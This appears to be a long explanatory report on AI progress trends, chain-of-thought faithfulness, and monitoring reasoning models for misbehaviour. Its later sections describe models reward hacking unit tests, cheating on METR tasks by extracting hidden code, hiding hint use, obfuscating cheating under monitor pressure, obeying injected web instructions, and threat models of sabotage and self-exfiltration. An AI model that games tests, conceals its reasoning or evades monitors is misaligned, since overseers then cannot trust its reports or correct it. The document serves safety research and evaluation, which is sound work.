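GPT-4 had a horizon of about four minutes, and GPT-5 had one of about three and a half hours. But the trend depends partly on which tasks METR includes. With its older set of tasks, the doubling time since 2024 was 109 days instead of 89. METR had also timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks that should take eight hours or more and relied on estimates for the rest.

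By May 2026, the best models had become too capable for the test, and METR warned that horizons above 16 hours were unreliable. In June, METR (2026) found that its result for GPT-5.6 Sol depended heavily on how it scored cheating. METR detected cheating more often in that model than in any other public model it had tested with the same software. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer.

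*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR's November update, added longer and more open-ended tasks. Some abilities were still improving exponentially, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), but models remained weaker on work that required judgement. When METR asked models to design new tests for AI, its staff found none of the designs useful.

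### Cause or coincidence

The index's speed-up began in April 2024, five months before o1-preview, and the 90 per cent interval for that date ends in August 2024. This timing is only weak evidence that something other than reasoning models caused the speed-up, because the analysis fitted two straight lines that had to meet at a point, so it could not show a sudden jump.

In September 2026, Epoch AI instead fitted separate lines to the best reasoning models and the best ordinary ones. Ordinary models gained 6 points a year and reasoning models 14. When o1-preview came out, the reasoning line was already 4.7 points above the other, or about nine months of progress at the ordinary pace. The two lines cross in February 2024 if extended backwards. A method that can't show a jump will therefore place the bend several months too early, so the April date is weak evidence about the cause.

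The jump also appears between closely related models. The scores below come from the same data.

| Ordinary model | Reasoning model | Difference in index |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 (133.1) | DeepSeek-R1 (139.7) | 6.6 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, October 2024 (134.3) | Claude 3.7 Sonnet (141.8) | 7.5 |
| Qwen3-235B Instruct, July 2025 (139.0) | Qwen3-235B Thinking, July 2025 (144.8) | 5.7 |
| Kimi K2, July 2025 (140.6) | Kimi K2 Thinking (146.1) | 5.5 |
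| GPT-4o, November 2024 (129.4) | o1 (142.7) | 13.3 |

Four of the five differences are close to one year of progress at the ordinary pace. DeepSeek's pair is the most convincing because both models have the same base. Even that difference may understate the effect of reasoning training, since DeepSeek-V3 had learned partly from the output of an earlier reasoning model. The OpenAI pair is the exception, but GPT-4o and o1 may differ in more than reasoning training. Together with the separate lines, these pairs are good evidence that reasoning caused a jump.

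The evidence that it also caused the faster pace afterwards is weaker. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested how well eight kinds of curve predicted later models. On three of four measures, including the index and METR's horizon, separate lines for reasoning and ordinary models did best overall. The reasoning line was two to three times as steep. But other accelerating curves also did well, and developers made several changes within the same few months. They used more reinforcement learning and more compute per answer, and had their models write chains of thought.

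The fourth measure, an index built from the programming test WeirdML V2, showed no acceleration. That test gives a model five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, conditions that recent training has not focused on. It also has only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so a speed-up would be hard to detect.

Epoch AI counts every model after February 2025 as a reasoning model, so the comparison between the two lines can't show how fast ordinary models would have improved if developers had kept putting their main effort into them. The size of a point on the index is also partly a matter of convention. *General capability* compares the index to IQ, where going from 85 to 100 isn't really the same increase as going from 115 to 130. METR's horizon is measured in human working time instead, and it also grew faster, which makes it less likely that the speed-up comes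 only from the index's scale.

By late 2026, any further acceleration could instead be explained by AI systems doing more of the research themselves. In November, METR reported on progress at Anthropic, including models the company had not released. Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* summarises METR's findings: capabilities there were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, and AI's own work probably accounted for most of the difference. Even if METR is right, reasoning may be an indirect cause, since the systems doing the research are reasoning models.

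Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, the chair and lead writers of the International AI Safety Report, reached a firmer judgement in 2025. In *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track*, they called reasoning models a major advance, mainly on problems with easily checked answers. They wrote that the gains had come largely without larger training runs, and concluded that capabilities were more likely to keep improving than to level off. That conclusion doesn't follow directly from the first claim, because a method that needs little computing power at first can bring fast gains for a while and then need much more.

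### Gains that users pay for

Toby Ord, a researcher at Oxford, argued in *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* in November 2025 that this was about to happen. He compared the gains from more reinforcement learning with those from longer thinking.

He first looked at the same two Claude models that Epoch AI had compared. At an equal number of tokens, Claude 3.7 Sonnet did only slightly better than its predecessor. Most of its advantage came from chains of thought about 30 times as long. Reasoning training might add 1 per cent to the cost of training, but the longer chains of thought make each answer about 30 times as expensive to produce.

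Epoch AI's even split and Ord's uneven one come from the same data. They differ partly because Ord holds the number of tokens fixed, while Epoch AI compares the models as they normally run. But any split is partly arbitrary, because neither training nor longer thinking achieves much without the other. Suppose an ordinary model scores 20 per cent with short chains of thought and 25 with long ones, while a reasoning model scores 30 and 70 (these numbers are invented). If we add training first, it contributes 10 points and longer thinking contributes 40. If we add longer thinking first, it contributes 5 points and training contributes 45.

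Ord then compared the two charts that OpenAI had published with o1, each covering a hundredfold increase in compute. Longer thinking raised accuracy on AIME from about 20 to 80 per cent, while more reinforcement learning raised it only from about 33 to 66. Each tenfold increase thus added about 30 points for thinking and 16 or 17 for reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning therefore needs about twice as many tenfold increases for the same gain, so matching 100 times more thinking takes about 10,000 times more reinforcement learning. A later chart covering o1 and o3 fits this pattern, with accuracy rising from about 26 to 88 per cent over a 10,000-fold increase in reinforcement learning.

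At first, developers could improve models through reinforcement learning with little extra compute, because they had started by using almost none for it. The table shows how each further tenfold increase in reinforcement learning compute affects total training compute.

| Reinforcement learning relative to pretraining | Total relative to pretraining | Effect of ten times more reinforcement learning on the total |
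|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.01 | 1.09 times |
| 10% | 1.1 | 1.8 times |
| 100% | 2 | 5.5 times |
| 1,000% | 11 | 9.2 times |

A chart from xAI's launch of Grok 4 in July 2025 suggested the company had already reached the third row, and Ord thought the other leading companies were not far behind. He roughly estimated that a step as large as the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4 would take a million times more reinforcement learning, which is out of reach. He expected perhaps one or two more jumps from reinforcement learning. After that, most further gains would have to come from longer thinking, which in his view gives a model more time to solve a problem without making it more intelligent.

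His numbers depend on a few charts from one company, since other developers keep such curves secret. He also assumes that the methods stay the same while the compute grows. The cost of reaching the same score on ARC-AGI-1 has fallen, which suggests that the methods improved. Training on similar puzzles explains part of the drop, but longer thinking alone would not have made the score so much cheaper to reach.

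Ord had also suggested that spending might shift from training models to running them for customers. That could weaken the advantage of large companies, which spread a high training cost over many users. He raised the opposite possibility too, that developers would use most of their compute internally to produce reasoning to train the next model. Epoch AI expected the two effects to roughly cancel out. Earlier methods for trading compute between training and running models had not changed the balance much, but Epoch AI acknowledged that there was little data on whether reasoning would.

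### The slowdown forecast for 2026

Earlier in 2025, Epoch AI had made a forecast similar to Ord's. According to *How far can reasoning models scale*, o3 had taken ten times as much reasoning training as o1, which came out four months before it. At that pace, reasoning training would catch up with total training compute, perhaps within a year. Its growth would then have to slow to that of total training compute, about fourfold a year, and progress in reasoning models might slow as well.

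The starting point was uncertain because the known figures differed widely. Reasoning training took an estimated 6 × 10²³ operations for R1, about 10²³ for Nvidia's Llama-Nemotron Ultra (less than 1 per cent of the computation used to pretrain its base model), and less than 10²⁰ for Microsoft's Phi-4-reasoning. The last two had first learned from the output of other reasoning models, so their figures were a poor guide to how much computation a leading developer needed.

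If xAI's chart is accurate, the first part of the forecast came true at one company within months. There is no sign yet of the second part. The best score on the Capabilities Index rose at 14.8 points a year from o1-mini in September 2024 to GPT-5 in August 2025, and at 14.9 points a year from GPT-5 to Claude Fable 5 in June 2026.

This doesn't refute the argument about compute, because leading developers have not published how much reinforcement learning their 2026 models received. They may have made up for slower growth in compute with better methods or stronger base models, and Epoch AI had said that better methods or data might keep progress fast. *METR time horizons now 10x year*, a forum post from early 2026, predicted the slowdown for 2026 or 2027, so it could still come in 2027.

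Forecasters should also be careful about extrapolating from benchmarks to real work. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* compares the benchmark trends with OpenAI's data on its own research work. From June to October 2026, the length of real tasks that OpenAI's models completed 80 per cent of the time grew much more slowly than extrapolations of METR's trend predicted. METR's original tasks are scored automatically, so forecasts based on them will tend to be too optimistic about work whose results a person must judge.

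### Thresholds in training compute

Several laws use training compute to decide which models need extra scrutiny. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act set the threshold for frontier models at 10²⁶ operations. The EU count includes all computation used to improve a model before release, and California's explicitly includes fine-tuning and reinforcement learning.

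Counting reasoning training towards the European threshold of 10²⁵ operations makes little difference when there is so little of it. If it adds 20 per cent to a model's training compute, the model crosses the threshold only if its base had already used more than 8.3 × 10²⁴ operations. Yet that 20 per cent can improve results on some tests as much as a tenfold increase in compute would. The table compares five models, using Epoch AI's compute estimates and index scores. The compute figure for R1 is the sum of the estimates for pretraining and reasoning training.

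| Model | Training compute (operations) | Capabilities Index | Above 10²⁵? | Above 10²⁶? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B, July 2024 | 4 × 10²⁵ | 129.0 | yes | no |
| DeepSeek-R1, January 2025 | 3.6 × 10²⁴ | 139.7 | no | no |
| o4-mini, April 2025 | probably below 10²⁵ | 146.4 | probably not | no |
| Grok 4, July 2025 | 5 × 10²⁶ | 146.9 | yes | yes |
| Kimi K2 Thinking, November 2025 | 4.2 × 10²⁴ | 146.1 | no | no |

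Kimi K2 Thinking scored within a point of Grok 4 with less than a hundredth of the compute. It also scored 17 points above Llama 3.1 405B, an older model that exceeds the European compute threshold. Only 5.5 of those points separate it from Kimi K2 without reasoning, which scored 140.6, so reasoning isn't the main reason for the gap. Better pretraining and learning from other models' output can also make a compute threshold outdated.

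Lowering the threshold would not solve the problem. A threshold of 10²⁴ operations would cover R1 and Kimi K2 Thinking, but also Alibaba's Qwen2-72B from 2024, which used about 3 × 10²⁴ operations and has an index of only 125. Multiplying the compute of every reasoning model by ten would not work either, because the estimated gain ranges from 1 to 100 times and depends on the task.

There is another gap in the rules when one company adds reasoning to another company's model. Under European Commission guidelines from July 2025, a company that modifies a model generally takes on a provider's duties if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. Reasoning training that uses 5 or 20 per cent of the original compute falls below that threshold, and distillation needs far less. DeepSeek's 800,000 training examples come to about 4.3 billion tokens, while Alibaba pretrained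 its Qwen2.5 models on up to 18 trillion. One pass through the examples is therefore about 0.02 per cent of the original training, but it was enough to bring a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model close to R1's score on AIME.

Training compute is still a convenient first filter because developers can estimate it before a model is finished, and very large runs are hard to hide. It will also catch more of the leading reasoning models if reinforcement learning now takes as much compute as pretraining, as it apparently did for Grok 4. It works worst for smaller models that acquire their reasoning from larger ones with little compute. Regulators need a way to act on the measured capability of those models. The AI Act provides one by letting the Commission designate a model below the compute threshold as posing systemic risk.

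### Safety tests at a single budget

None of these thresholds count the compute a model uses after release, although the model's performance depends on it. Ord found that scores on reasoning tests often rise from about 20 to 80 per cent when a model gets 100 times more compute for thinking. If a dangerous task followed the same curve, a model that succeeded 20 per cent of the time in a safety test could succeed 80 per cent of the time for an attacker who used 100 times more compute.

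A tester can reduce this risk by measuring performance at several budgets. In an invented example, a model breaks into a test system in 10 per cent of runs at $1 each, 25 per cent at $10 and 40 per cent at $100. A report that gives only the first figure makes the model look fairly safe. From all three, a reader could project a success rate above half at $1,000, although the curve may level off before that, as it did for repeated repair in competitive programming. If the score has stopped rising over the last tenfold increase in budget, the tester has more reason to treat it as the model's limit under those conditions.

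The number of separate attempts also matters, because an attacker who can see at once whether a break-in worked needs only one success. For such tasks, pass@k at a large k is more relevant than the average score.

METR limits the tokens and time for each run, then checks whether the model had enough tokens. That check can catch runs that ended too early, but it doesn't measure what the model could achieve with a much larger budget and repeated attempts or a different harness.

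The right budget also changes with prices. If running a model becomes ten times cheaper, an attacker with the same money can afford ten times as much computation per task. Testers who want a result to stay valid for a year or two therefore have to spend more per task than a realistic attacker would today.

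## Whether models say what influenced their answers

A chain of thought can help a model reach an answer and still leave out part of what led to it. Faithfulness is the degree to which a chain of thought reflects what produced the answer. Anyone who reads a model's reasoning to find out why it did something depends on that reasoning being faithful.

A chain of thought can be unfaithful by leaving out a cause of the answer or by inventing one. Suppose a model picks A because it saw an answer key next to the question. Its account is incomplete if it gives other reasons that did play a part but never mentions the key, and false if it gives a reason that had no effect on its choice. Neither kind of unfaithfulness proves an intention to deceive. Anthropic's *Claude 3.7 Sonnet System Card* points out that models, like people, may not give a complete account, or may find it inefficient to do so.

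### Two kinds of test

The essay *the case for CoT unfaithfulness is overstated* names two papers from 2023 that later work often cites. In one of them, *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Turpin and colleagues added a feature to the prompt that should not affect the answer, such as examples in which the right answer was always in the same position. The models' answers shifted, but their chains of thought did not mention the added feature.

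In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham and colleagues cut the chain of thought short, reworded it or inserted mistakes, then checked whether the answer changed. In the baker's problem, inserting a mistake could mean replacing 408 with 398 before the model subtracts the 289 rolls sold. If the model then answers 109, it was using the written number. If it still answers 119, it may have worked out the answer without the text, or it may have noticed the mistake. Young (2026) reports in *Lie to Me* that Lanham and colleagues found the text's influence on the answer varied considerably between tasks.

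Turpin's method shows whether a chain of thought mentions a factor known to have influenced the answer, while Lanham's shows whether the chain of thought itself influenced the answer. Much of the later disagreement comes from treating these as the same thing.

### The hint test

Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) applied Turpin's method to reasoning models in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. A model answers a multiple-choice question once without a hint and once with a hint that points to one option. If its answer changes to that option, the hint probably caused the change, and the researchers check the chain of thought for an acknowledgment of the hint's influence.

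They used six kinds of hint. The table shows how often Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged each one in an earlier run of the test, which Anthropic published in the model's system card. MMLU tests broad knowledge, and GPQA is the harder set of science questions.

| Hint | What the model sees | MMLU (%) | GPQA (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone's opinion | The user or a Stanford professor favours an option | 67 | 55 |
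| Earlier answer | The model's own previous turn already chose an option | 2 | 0 |
| Visual pattern | In the example questions, a symbol or a fixed position marks the right option | 39 | 11 |
| Metadata | Data attached to the question includes an answer | 20 | 6 |
| Grader code | The program that marks the answer shows which option it accepts | 0 | 0 |
| Unauthorised access | A message says the model has broken into the system, and gives the answer | 52 | 42 |
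| Average | | 30 | 19 |

Suppose a model is asked which of four metals melts at the lowest temperature and answers C. When given metadata that lists A as the answer, it switches to A. Its chain of thought scores 1 if it says that the model chose A because the metadata gives A. It scores 0 if it compares the metals, gets one melting point wrong and concludes A without mentioning the metadata. It also scores 0 if it argues for A from the melting points and only remarks at the end that the metadata agrees, because the text doesn't present the metadata as the cause of the answer.

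The average over all such switches is the raw score. But models sometimes change their answers for no particular reason, and a chain of thought can't be expected to mention a hint that had no effect. The later study therefore corrected for chance, on the assumption that random switches land equally often on each option. As a formula, this is

faithfulness = m / (h − o / (n − 2))

where h is the number of switches to the hinted option, m is the number of those in which the chain of thought credits the hint, o is the number of switches to any other option, and n is the number of options. Suppose the model switches to the hinted option on 250 of 1,000 four-option questions and credits the hint in 50 of those cases. The raw score is 20 per cent. If it also switches to one of the two remaining options 100 times, about 50 switches to each must be random, so about 50 of the 250 switches to the hinted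 option are probably random too. The corrected score is 50 out of 200, or 25 per cent.

This correction is too small when a model has already ruled out some options, or when the hint is right and the model finds the same answer by itself. METR ran Claude 3.7 Sonnet twice on GPQA Diamond without any hints. Of the 52 questions it got wrong the first time, it got 16 right the second time.

### Low scores that depend on the judge

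Young reports that, in tests by Chen and colleagues, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hints that had changed its answer 25 per cent of the time on average, and DeepSeek-R1 39 per cent. Reinforcement learning that rewarded correct answers improved faithfulness modestly before levelling off. A reward that depends only on the answer gives a model no incentive to write down where the answer came from. When another experiment rewarded models for exploiting hints, they came to use the hints more but mentioned doing so less than 2 per cent of the time.

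Young then ran a similar test on 12 open models, using only hints that pointed to a wrong answer. In the 10,276 cases where a hint changed the answer, the models acknowledged it 69.7 per cent of the time on average, ranging from 39.7 to 89.9 per cent across models. Model size explained almost none of the difference. R1 scored 74.8 per cent, nearly twice as high as in Anthropic's study. Young suggests that this was because the new hints were more explicit, the judge was more lenient, and the version of R1 may have changed.

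Measured faithfulness can depend more on the judge than on the model. For prompts that included a professor's opinion, Young's main judge, a Claude model, rated 53.9 per cent of the chains of thought as faithful. A second procedure, which first searched for phrases such as "professor said", rated 97.3 per cent as faithful. The models nearly always mentioned the professor, but the main judge often did not classify their reasoning as relying on the professor's opinion. The figures of 25 and 39 per cent for Claude and R1 are still good evidence that models leave out things that influenced their answers, but a different judge could have produced different figures.

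How often a model acknowledges a hint also depends on the kind of hint. Young cites a study by Cornish and Rogers in which R1 acknowledged harmful hints in logic puzzles 94.6 per cent of the time and helpful ones less than 2 per cent of the time. This may be because a misleading hint conflicts with the model's own working, so the model has to address the conflict in writing, whereas a helpful hint creates no such conflict.

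Models disclose even less in their final answers than in their chains of thought. In *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, Young (2026) took 10,506 cases where a model had followed a hint and searched both texts for words related to it. In 55.4 per cent of cases, the words appeared in the chain of thought but not in the answer, while the reverse happened in only 0.5 per cent. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b used such words in 93 per cent of its chains of thought and in none of its 819 answers. The search was crude, since its list included everyday words such as "source", "pattern" and "consistent", but the difference is large.

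Unfaithful reasoning also occurs without planted hints. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) examined chains of thought that presented clearly illogical steps as sound. The researchers tested whether models could detect these steps by showing them their own work in a separate conversation. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with extended thinking off, flagged all 13 questions on which a person had confirmed such an error. But it also flagged 40 of the 56 other questions, so this is only weak evidence that the model could detect the errors when it made them.

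### Hints that need no working out

A model can copy an answer from a hint without writing out any steps. METR's *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* (2025) therefore argues that the hint test can't show whether reasoning is visible on tasks that do require written steps. METR agrees that people shouldn't take everything in a chain of thought at face value, but asks whether it contains enough information to be useful for monitoring.

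To test this, METR built 131 hints, many of which pointed to the answer only indirectly. One looked like a note in a software project's history and gave the expected answer as the length of a Latin phrase plus 4,002, which is 4,056 because the phrase has 54 characters. METR measured how hard each hint was by asking the model to solve it without writing anything first. It classed a hint as trivial if the model gave the right answer at least 99 per cent of the time, and concluded that the hint required a chain of thought if the model did so at most 1 per cent of the time. The three hints METR had copied from Anthropic's test were trivial for every model.

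METR also replaced the multiple-choice questions with hard mathematics problems whose answers are whole numbers. It kept only problems that a model had failed in all ten attempts, so a correct answer almost certainly came from the hint. The models were Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4 and Qwen3-235B.

In 21,272 runs with hints that required a chain of thought, METR found three in which a model may have neither shown its steps nor mentioned the hint. The model may have solved the problem honestly in those three runs. A separate model that saw the chain of thought but not the hint could detect hint use in 99.3 per cent of runs, including most runs with trivial hints.

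The near-perfect result depends on a relaxed definition of faithfulness. Suppose the hint is "7 + 8 × 2", and the model writes that it dreamed it should multiply 8 by 2, then adds 7 and answers 23. METR counts this as faithful in the relaxed sense because the model shows every step of the calculation, even though it invents the source of the numbers. By the stricter standard, which requires the chain of thought to acknowledge the hint, the models were unreliable even on complex hints. Readers could therefore follow the models' calculations but could not always trust the reasons given for them.

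METR's argument depends on the same limit as the cups puzzle. The model has to write down its intermediate results, but not necessarily in a form people can read. To see whether models would disguise their steps, specialists from the security company Gray Swan spent 119 hours writing prompts that told them to. One prompt told the model to talk like a caveman and get its answers from trees and stars. The model attributed its answer to the stars, but still wrote out the calculation 56,892 % 100 = 92, where % gives the remainder after division. None of the prompts made the models hide their steps on hard hints. Training might still make them do so, but METR did not test that.

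According to METR, Google DeepMind reached many similar findings in parallel work with models that had only been prompted to reason. These experiments are good evidence that written reasoning is informative when a task requires it. They provide little evidence about harmful behaviour that takes no working out, such as METR's examples of flattering a user, letting a protected characteristic influence the review of a CV, and behaving slightly differently during a test. Developers may be able to make some bad behaviour harder to carry out without written reasoning. For instance, a model might be able to lie without written steps, but two copies questioned separately would have to settle on the same lie. How much this helps depends on what models can do without writing, which changes as they improve.

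### Unmentioned hints that work through the text

*Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) argues that a chain of thought is neither necessary nor sufficient for understanding a model reliably. It recommends continuing to use chains of thought for communication and monitoring, but checking them by other methods. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (Zaman and Srivastava, 2025) responded to an earlier version of the paper. It objects to counting every omission as unfaithfulness, because a short text can't describe everything that happens inside a model, and argues that many chains of thought that fail the hint test are incomplete but still reflect real reasoning.

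The researchers first ran the hint test on three small chat models, which failed to mention the hint in at least 80 per cent of cases. They then applied other tests to those failures. When they replaced the whole chain of thought with three dots, the answer changed in more than 20 per cent of cases in many of the experiments, and in 60 per cent in one. They also tried to make a model unlearn a single step of its reasoning by adjusting its parameters. For Llama 3.2 3B, at least half of the chains of thought they could test this way contained a step whose unlearning changed the answer.

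Zaman and Srivastava sampled many chains of thought per question to distinguish explanations that leave out the hint from invented ones. They calculated the chance that at least one of k chains mentions the hint, using the same formula as pass@k. With 16 attempts and a professor's hint, this chance was close to 90 per cent for Gemma 3 4B but below 50 per cent for the other two models. Extra attempts made little difference for hints in metadata or visual patterns. However, someone monitoring a model usually sees only one chain of thought, so a mention that would have appeared in another doesn't help them.

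Their most informative experiment measures how much of a hint's effect passes through the text. It combines prompts with chains of thought that the model wrote for a different prompt:

direct effect = p(hint, old chain) − p(no hint, old chain)
indirect effect = p(no hint, new chain) − p(no hint, old chain)

Here p is the probability of the hinted answer, the old chain is the one the model wrote without the hint, and the new chain is the one it wrote with it. In an invented example, p starts at 10 per cent. Adding the hint but keeping the old chain raises p to 40 per cent, so the direct effect is 30 points. Removing the hint but supplying the new chain gives 35 per cent, so the indirect effect is 25 points. The new chain never mentions the hint, but it makes the hinted answer more likely even when the hint is removed.

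With the professor's hint, the indirect effect (through the text) was clearly above zero for all three small models. With the metadata hint, the direct effect was usually larger. The reasoning model Qwen3-32B had a negative indirect effect with metadata, so the hint must have worked by some route other than the text.

One weakness is the judge used to detect mentions of the hint in chains of thought. Only 36 per cent of the mentions it flagged were real, and it detected only 31 per cent of the real ones. Zaman and Srivastava repeated the dots and unlearning tests on chains that contained no words from the hint and reached the same conclusions. The judge's errors are a more serious problem for the experiment with repeated attempts, because each extra chain is another chance for a false positive. False positives probably don't explain the whole result, though, since they should also have raised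 the scores for metadata.

These experiments show that a chain of thought can influence an answer without mentioning the hint, so its influence doesn't make it a good explanation. For example, a model may follow a professor's suggestion by writing a one-sided argument for it. The model uses that argument to reach its answer, but the reader doesn't learn why the argument is one-sided.

### What rewards for right answers do to the steps

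Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards might be expected to make models rely on their reasoning, since useful steps lead to more correct answers. *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, from April 2026, tested this with two measures. Causal importance of reasoning (CIR) refines Lanham's method of cutting the text short:

CIR = (1/T) Σ_k JS(p_k, p_T)

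T is the number of tokens in the chain of thought, and the sum runs over every k from 1 to T. p_k is the probability of the model's answer if the researchers stop the chain after k tokens, and p_T is its probability after the whole chain. JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero when two probabilities are equal and grows as they move apart. If the answer has a probability of 90 per cent throughout the chain, CIR is zero and the text made no difference. If the probability is 10 per cent for the first four fifths of the chain and 90 per cent after that, CIR is about 0.42 bits.

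The other measure, sufficiency of reasoning (SR), shows whether an outsider could check the work. The researchers delete the answer from the chain of thought and give the rest to a second model, once with the question and once without it. The chain scores 1 if the second model gives the same answer both times, and 0 if not. The standard is lenient because a chain can pass with some steps missing.

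The researchers trained Qwen2.5-3B on each of 40 tasks with rewards for correct answers. Accuracy improved, but CIR fell on 19 tasks and SR fell on 17. On 18 tasks, CIR ended below 0.1, which means the model had practically settled on its answer before it wrote anything. Both measures rose reliably only on tasks where accuracy improved by more than 50 points.

The likely reason is that the model didn't need written steps for many of these tasks. Where both measures ended below 0.15, a version trained to answer directly did about as well or better. This fits METR's argument that the text is informative mainly when the task requires written steps. But the main results come from a small model with no prior reasoning training, so the proportions may be quite different for a leading reasoning model.

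Training on a small number of good worked solutions before reinforcement learning raised both CIR and SR, and both then continued to rise. Adding the two measures to the reward also raised them, without reducing accuracy or requiring worked solutions. However, neither measure would detect that a model had left out a hint. A one-sided argument for the professor's answer could score well on both, because the model relies on the argument and an outsider who read it would reach the same conclusion.

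## Reading the chain of thought to catch misbehaviour

One sentence about a model's plan can be enough to catch it cheating, even without a full account of what led to its answer. In March 2025, OpenAI reported an experiment that looked for such sentences in a reasoning model during training. The model had to complete a partly written program so that it passed all of its unit tests, which are small checks that code gives the right results. It alternated between writing a chain of thought and taking actions such as opening or editing files. A second model, the monitor, read both the chain of thought and the actions and flagged attempts to get round the tests.

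Suppose a model has to write a program that works out how many rolls a baker has left, and the test expects 119. A program that always returns 119 will pass. Someone who sees only the code might think the model forgot to replace a placeholder, but a chain of thought that includes "Let's hack" leaves less doubt that the model cheated deliberately. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) gives that phrase as one of several typical of models that exploit flaws in their rewards.

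During training, the model found two hacks that worked in nearly all of its programming environments. OpenAI called the monitor very successful at flagging attempts at such hacks. Korbak and colleagues cite Baker and colleagues' experiment as evidence that monitors can catch more misbehaviour by reading the chain of thought than by watching only actions.

### Why developers avoid penalising the chain

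If a monitor can detect cheating, a developer might want to lower the model's reward whenever the monitor flags it. Baker and colleagues tried this. According to *A Near-Zero Monitor Readout Is Not Evidence of Behavioral Control* (2026), they found that including the monitor in the reward can lead to obfuscated hacking, in which the model still cheats but its chain of thought no longer shows it.

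GRPO, the algorithm that trained R1, shows how this could happen. Suppose a task is so hard that none of eight attempts solves it honestly. Four attempts fail, three cheat and write down the plan, and one cheats without mentioning it. All four cheats pass the tests, but the monitor catches the three open ones, so only the silent cheat keeps its reward of 1. It then gets an advantage of +2.65, and the other seven attempts get −0.38. The update makes silent cheating more likely and discourages honest failure as much as open cheating. If some honest attempts had succeeded, they would have earned the same reward as the silent cheat, so the danger should be greatest on tasks the model can't yet solve.

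The developer may not notice that a model has learned to hide its cheating, because the monitor flags fewer attempts whether the model cheats less or hides it better. Researchers therefore advise developers to be very cautious about rewarding or penalising a model's chain of thought. This means hiding the chain from graders (the programs or models that score attempts during training) and using monitors only to detect problems.

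Korbak and colleagues allow exceptions to this rule. They think that some supervision of the chain might make models reason more safely, and that a developer could reasonably accept a small loss of monitorability for a large improvement in behaviour. They also point out that developers apply a less direct form of pressure when they use a monitor to find and close loopholes in their training environments, because the loopholes that remain will tend to be the ones the monitor can't detect.

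Hiding the chain of thought from graders doesn't always keep it informative. *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) describes models trained with flawed rewards on three kinds of task. The models learned to exploit the flaws in at least 59 per cent of attempts at coding tasks and at least 93 per cent on the other two kinds, while control models did so 5 per cent of the time on average. Monitors mostly failed to detect this, though they succeeded more often when the chain stayed long and included a draft of the solution. Replacing a weak monitor with a much stronger one helped only a little, because the chain didn't contain the information it needed.

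### Necessity and propensity

Korbak and colleagues published their position paper in July 2025. Its roughly 40 authors came from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and the UK AI Security Institute, among others. They give two reasons why a chain of thought may reveal misbehaviour.

One reason is necessity. As in the cups puzzle, a long enough series of dependent steps has to pass through the text, so if a harmful plan takes that much reasoning, some of it must appear in the chain. People can usually read the chain because models learn from human language in pretraining and tend to use words in their ordinary sense. In METR's experiments with complex hints, models almost always showed their calculations, which supports this part of the argument.

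The other reason is that models often write down their thoughts even when they don't need to. One model that was following hidden instructions on a web page wrote, "I'm transferring money because the website instructed me to". Such remarks help a monitor, but the model doesn't have to make them, and a penalty for long chains, for example, could remove them.

When a monitor finds nothing suspicious in the chain of thought, that is only weak evidence of good behaviour if the model could have done the task without writing out its reasoning. It is better evidence on a hard task, but not proof. Korbak and colleagues acknowledge that the chain could contain innocent reasoning while the incriminating part stays in the model's activations, the values it calculates inside its layers. They think that many of the most serious harms require long reasoning, such as sabotage or a model copying itself out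 of a company's systems, because these involve planning and avoiding detection. But some may not, since an AI agent that already has access to something important could do damage with a single command.

"Chain of Thought Monitorability: A New and Fragile Opportunity for AI Safety" recommends that developers measure monitorability, publish the results and consider them when making decisions about training and release. If monitorability fell during training, for instance, a developer could go back to an earlier version of the model.

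### How to score a monitor

There were few ways to measure monitorability when OpenAI published *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* in December 2025. The paper defines monitorability as a monitor's ability to predict properties of interest about a model's behaviour. It depends on the monitor as well as the model, and on whether the monitor sees the chain of thought, the actions or both. It differs from faithfulness because a monitor may recognise a hint from the model's calculations even if the model never mentions it.

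OpenAI's suite has 13 evaluations in 24 environments. They fall into three types:

- Intervention evaluations change something in the prompt, such as adding a hint, and test whether the monitor can tell that the change influenced the model. The hint test is the model for this type.
- Process evaluations use problems with few possible solutions, such as a proof that needs certain theorems. Experts list the possible routes, and the monitor has to identify the steps the model took.
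- Outcome-property evaluations test whether the monitor can predict something measurable about the result, such as whether a program cheats on its tests.

A simple percentage of correct verdicts would be misleading. If a model cheats in 5 per cent of runs, a monitor that never flags anything is right 95 per cent of the time. The main score is therefore g-mean², which *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026) gives as

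g-mean² = true positive rate × true negative rate

The true positive rate is the share of cheating runs that the monitor flags, and the true negative rate is the share of honest runs that it does not flag. Here are four invented monitors, each tested on 100 cheating runs and 100 honest ones.

| Monitor | Cheating runs flagged | Honest runs flagged | g-mean² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fairly good | 80 | 10 | 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72 |
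| Flags at random | 50 | 50 | 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 |
| Flags everything | 100 | 100 | 1 × 0 = 0 |
| Flags nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 × 1 = 0 |

By this measure, the monitors in the experiments with flawed rewards did poorly. The best score was 0.34, not far above random flagging.

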